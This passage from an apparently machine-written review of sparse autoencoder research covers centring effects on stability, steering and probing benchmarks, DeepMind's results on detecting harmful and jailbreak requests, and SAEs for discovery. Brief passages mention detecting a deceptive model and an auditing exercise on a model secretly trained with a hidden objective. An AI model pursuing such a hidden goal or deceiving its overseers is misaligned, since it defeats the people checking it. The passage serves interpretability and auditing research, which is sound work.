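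Take the points (10, 1), (10, −1) and (11, 0), from a data set whose average is (10, 0). We can compare them as they are, or centre them by subtracting the average first:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Cosine similarity after centring |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | −1 |
| (10, 1) and (11, 0) | 0.995 | 0 |

The points in the first pair lie in opposite directions from the average, and those in the second pair lie in perpendicular directions. Without centring, both pairs look almost identical.

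Real activations have a smaller offset, but it still raises the similarity between centroids. When Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations, the mean cosine similarity between pairs of k-means centroids fell from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia-160m and from 0.298 to −0.001 on DINOv2. Any method that keeps its decoder directions near the uncentred centroids will therefore look somewhat stable, even if two runs share only the offset.

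The size of this effect depends on how similar the directions really are. If the offset makes up a share m of each vector's squared length, and the rest is perpendicular to it, a pair whose similarity after centring is s will have an uncentred similarity of

m + (1 − m) × s

With an offset of m = 0.362, unrelated directions score 0.36 instead of 0, and directions with a true similarity of 0.5 score 0.68. Identical directions score 1 with or without the offset. The offset alone can't explain the 0.927 on DINOv2, because with m = 0.298 and 2,000 otherwise unrelated latents in each run, picking the closest matches would give an average of about 0.4.

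It is also unclear whether the offset affected the published figures. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which would remove the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the software library, but the published figures may have come from other code. They also object to the division, because the coordinates of a language model's residual stream are arbitrary and rescaling them separately changes the angles between vectors. In their own experiments, Brzozowski and Chung only subtracted the average, so the offset can't account for the difference between 0.35 and 0.17.

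### What the critique leaves standing

Brzozowski and Chung confine their criticism to stability. They accept that the constraint keeps decoder directions from growing without limit and gives each one a clear geometric meaning, as a mixture of representative data points. Researchers could look up which centroids have the largest weights and inspect the images behind them. This helps to explain how a direction is built, though less so when the shift is larger. It doesn't guarantee that the direction represents one concept, because the constraint allows an equal mixture of, for example, rabbit ears and car wheels.

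The critique also doesn't cover the results on classifier directions and collages. Starting from centroids could have contributed to those results too, and running the same tests on an ordinary SAE that starts from centroids would help check this.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. An earlier study of DINOv2, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used the method to train an SAE with 32,000 latents and 128,000 centroids, and states that the method yields reproducible dictionaries. It describes its dictionary as "initialized at random", so the method doesn't always begin with an identity matrix. Comparing several such runs, each with its own centroids, would help to settle the dispute.

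Brzozowski and Chung (2026) make a competing proposal in *Aligned Training*. They leave the decoder directions free but constrain the encoder so that the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors is exactly 1. If an activation is three times a latent's decoder direction, the encoder then gives that latent a value of 3, before any bias. On Gemma-2-2B, pairs of TopK SAEs trained this way were closer to each other than ordinary pairs throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung ask for this kind of evidence from archetypal SAEs, but so far only they have reported it for their own method.

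## Steering and probing: do higher scores mean more useful features?

One way to check the measures discussed so far is to test whether SAEs help with tasks that matter to people who have no interest in features. Researchers have mostly tried steering, which changes a model's activations as it generates text to push the output towards a concept, and probing, which uses the activations to detect whether a concept is present. In 2025, simpler methods usually beat SAEs at both tasks in large comparisons, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority. SAEs with higher autointerpretability scores were only slightly better at steering. The better case for SAEs may be that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for.

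### Steering with AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with ten other ways of steering two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. Most of the other methods learned from these examples. For the SAE, the researchers used the latent that the description came from and steered by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations.

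The steered models then answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0. Fluent answers that leave out the concept and incoherent answers that repeat it therefore both score 0.

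The researchers also tested most of the methods as detectors, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where chance is 0.5. These are some of the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
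| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This method beat the SAE at both tasks.

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor results partly to inaccurate descriptions of its latents. If a description is wrong, the SAE method steers with the wrong latent, while the other methods learn the described concept from examples. Inaccurate descriptions seem to explain much of the failure at detection. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but it didn't improve steering.

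The linear probe shows that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly, even when it doesn't come from an SAE. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is a concept's signal plus unrelated noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). But only the first coordinate changes when the concept appears, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference in means would be (1, 0), which may be why it steered better than the probe.

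### Choosing latents with labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fired, and compared this with the post's tags using a version of F1 that corrects for how common a tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

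On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the answers included the concept, the latents came close to prompting. Skipping the check for an effect on the output made little difference, so latents that matched a tag mostly steered towards it.

The method picks concepts for which the SAE has a good latent, so this comparison isn't like for like. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests that the tags were easier concepts. The experiment shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well and that researchers can find them using labelled data, but not that an SAE will have such a latent for a concept chosen in advance.

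Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that successful steering would confirm what a latent represents. But steering uses only the decoder direction. In the SAE whose decoder Chanin shuffled, a latent could fire on one concept and steer towards another, so successful steering can't confirm a description of when a latent fires. The Stack Exchange tags did check when latents fire separately from steering. Steering is also unnatural, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call it an exercise in "controlled damage". It holds a latent at a high value on every token, when normally only about 10 of these SAEs' 131,000 latents are active at once.

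### Ninety SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better autointerpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they calculated SAEBench's autointerpretability score from 1,000 latents, then steered with 100 of those latents and scored the results as in AxBench.

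Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of SAE pairs in which the SAE with the higher autointerpretability score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

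The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Active latents per token | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each column covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly different from zero. The six values average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so part of the overall correlation may come from differences in sparsity that affect both scores. Noise in either score would also weaken the correlation, and the steering scores came from only a few instructions per latent.

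These are correlations between the averages of whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the latents with better descriptions within one SAE are also better for steering. The relationship within an SAE could be quite different, as it was within single layers of some image classifiers.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Wang, Hu and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose latents for steering. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how the model's next-token probabilities changed, using

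C = −(1/k) Σ log p

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. They ranked latents by the absolute size of the change in C. This measures how much a latent affects the output, but not whether the effect has anything to do with the latent's description.

The paper interprets a fall in C as greater confidence, but C can also rise when the model becomes more confident in its first choice. With k = 2, changing the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.8 and 0.1 raises C from 1.04 to 1.26. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking, which ignores the sign of the change.

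Selecting latents in this way roughly doubled the steering score or better:

| | No selection | Earlier selection method | Selection by change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The earlier method also selects latents by their effect on the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over it, but the improvements calculated from the averages in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which favours groups that scored well by chance.

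They also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection, with a τ of −0.069. But this number compares the autointerpretability score with the percentage gain from selection, and not with how well the selected latents steer. Take two invented SAEs:

| | Autointerpretability | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
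| Second SAE | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |

The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but it gains less from selection. A τ near zero therefore shows that autointerpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection. Testing whether autointerpretability still predicts steering among the selected latents would require correlating it with the third column.

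### Probing under difficult conditions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The ordinary probes used the whole activation vector at the last token of a text, while the SAE probes used only 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing.

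SAE latents are calculated from the model's activations, so they can't add information, and a probe trained on plenty of good data gains little from them. Researchers hoped SAEs would help when data are scarce or unreliable. If a few latents match the concept, a probe that uses only those is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined two researchers. One can choose among five kinds of ordinary probe, and the other can also choose an SAE probe. Each picks a probe using validation data and then tests it on new examples, because it would be unfair to train many SAE probes and report whichever did best on the test set. SAEs are useful if the second researcher does better.

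With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the second researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse on average. SAEs still brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Another test flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This also corrupts the validation data, so the test compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did worse on average.

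The last condition used eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language or featured cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Ordinary probes generally did better here too.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens. More than half of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes more of the text than the ordinary probes had.

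### Useful latents and correct descriptions

Some of the failures show what individual latents represent. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent failed to detect the concept across languages, but it still has a clear meaning, which is the English phrase.

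Another latent distinguished places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the description is wrong. It could instead be incomplete, since the latent might respond to Italian places in a list of places and to authors' names in scientific papers. Either way, someone choosing latents by their descriptions would not have found this one.

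A latent can also score well for an irrelevant reason. One latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts in that data set were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The latent detects punctuation well, but its score on this task reflects a flaw in the data.

The most interesting case involved CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled by people as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences labelled grammatical on which it fired were actually ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Where the vote and label differed, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate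 overall, so the latent must have been less accurate where the label was right. Logistic regression had also pointed to the same kind of labelling error.

### Why DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published similar results in an update on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They argued that if SAEs will ever support ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make possible something that is hard to do without them. They tested whether SAEs could detect harmful requests, including requests with jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen in training.

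An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single latent did less well, even after the team trained its SAEs further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe, but they did worse on the new data than on familiar data, the opposite of what the team had expected from good SAEs. The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored lower than one trained on the original activations, by about 0.05 on the new data and about 0.002 on familiar data.

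Smith and colleagues call these results disheartening but say the results alone would not have made them change direction. They also cite the results on AxBench and the 113 tasks, a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and known problems such as poor sensitivity. The few clear successes seemed niche or contrived to them. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. They planned to work on other topics, such as comparing models, but did not rule out returning to SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating mysterious failures.

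It is less clear what the harmful-request experiment shows about the latents. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case a good SAE would have no latent for it, while a probe could combine many related concepts. Or the feature may exist and the SAE may have missed it. Smith and colleagues don't think their data can distinguish between these possibilities. In the discussion below the update, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argues that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents might not produce better probes. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the latents are real. This seems right, but it also means that successful probing results can't provide much support for SAEs.

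### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

The DeepMind team did get one positive result from the SAE, which helped them find a flaw in their data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, which also helped the ordinary probes, so the final comparison probably understates what the SAE contributed.

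*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE is more useful when researchers don't know which concept they need, because it gives them a long list of candidates to search. In probing and steering, researchers start with a concept, and if they can describe it or collect examples of it, they have many other methods to choose from.

One study looked at which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

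Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it could still give researchers the idea of labelling protests, and their labels would cover all of those headlines. Labelling would also expose a wrong description, because the described concept would probably not predict engagement, especially on headlines the researchers had not used to select the latents. But labelling cannot reveal a concept for which the SAE has no latent.

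This kind of success is weak evidence that a latent is a feature of a language model, because a latent only has to pick out a useful category of text to generate a good hypothesis about headlines. Another example in Peng and colleagues does concern the model itself. A language model had completed a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers then confirmed this by changing the activations, which provided the evidence that the model used these latents.

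Researchers have also used SAEs to compare models and to find problems in training data. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison where the larger of two OLMo2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. In another case, researchers used latents to predict which answers people preferred in chatbot training data, and found that the data often favoured toxic answers. Both findings can be true even if the latents don't match anything a model computes, and researchers could confirm both by reading the texts.

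It is still unclear whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Marks mentions an auditing exercise where investigators looked for an objective that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. SAEs had seemed to do well, but searching the training data by meaning also proved effective. Another participant in the discussion thinks SAEs are a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but doubts that they are better than methods that need no access to a model's activations and no compute-intensive training beforehand.

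Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in removing an unwanted influence when nobody has data that isolate it. In an experiment on the same biographies as SCR, he and his colleagues interpreted latents to find those related to gender, then removed their influence on a profession classifier without using any gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and is less confident that the method will work on harder tasks.
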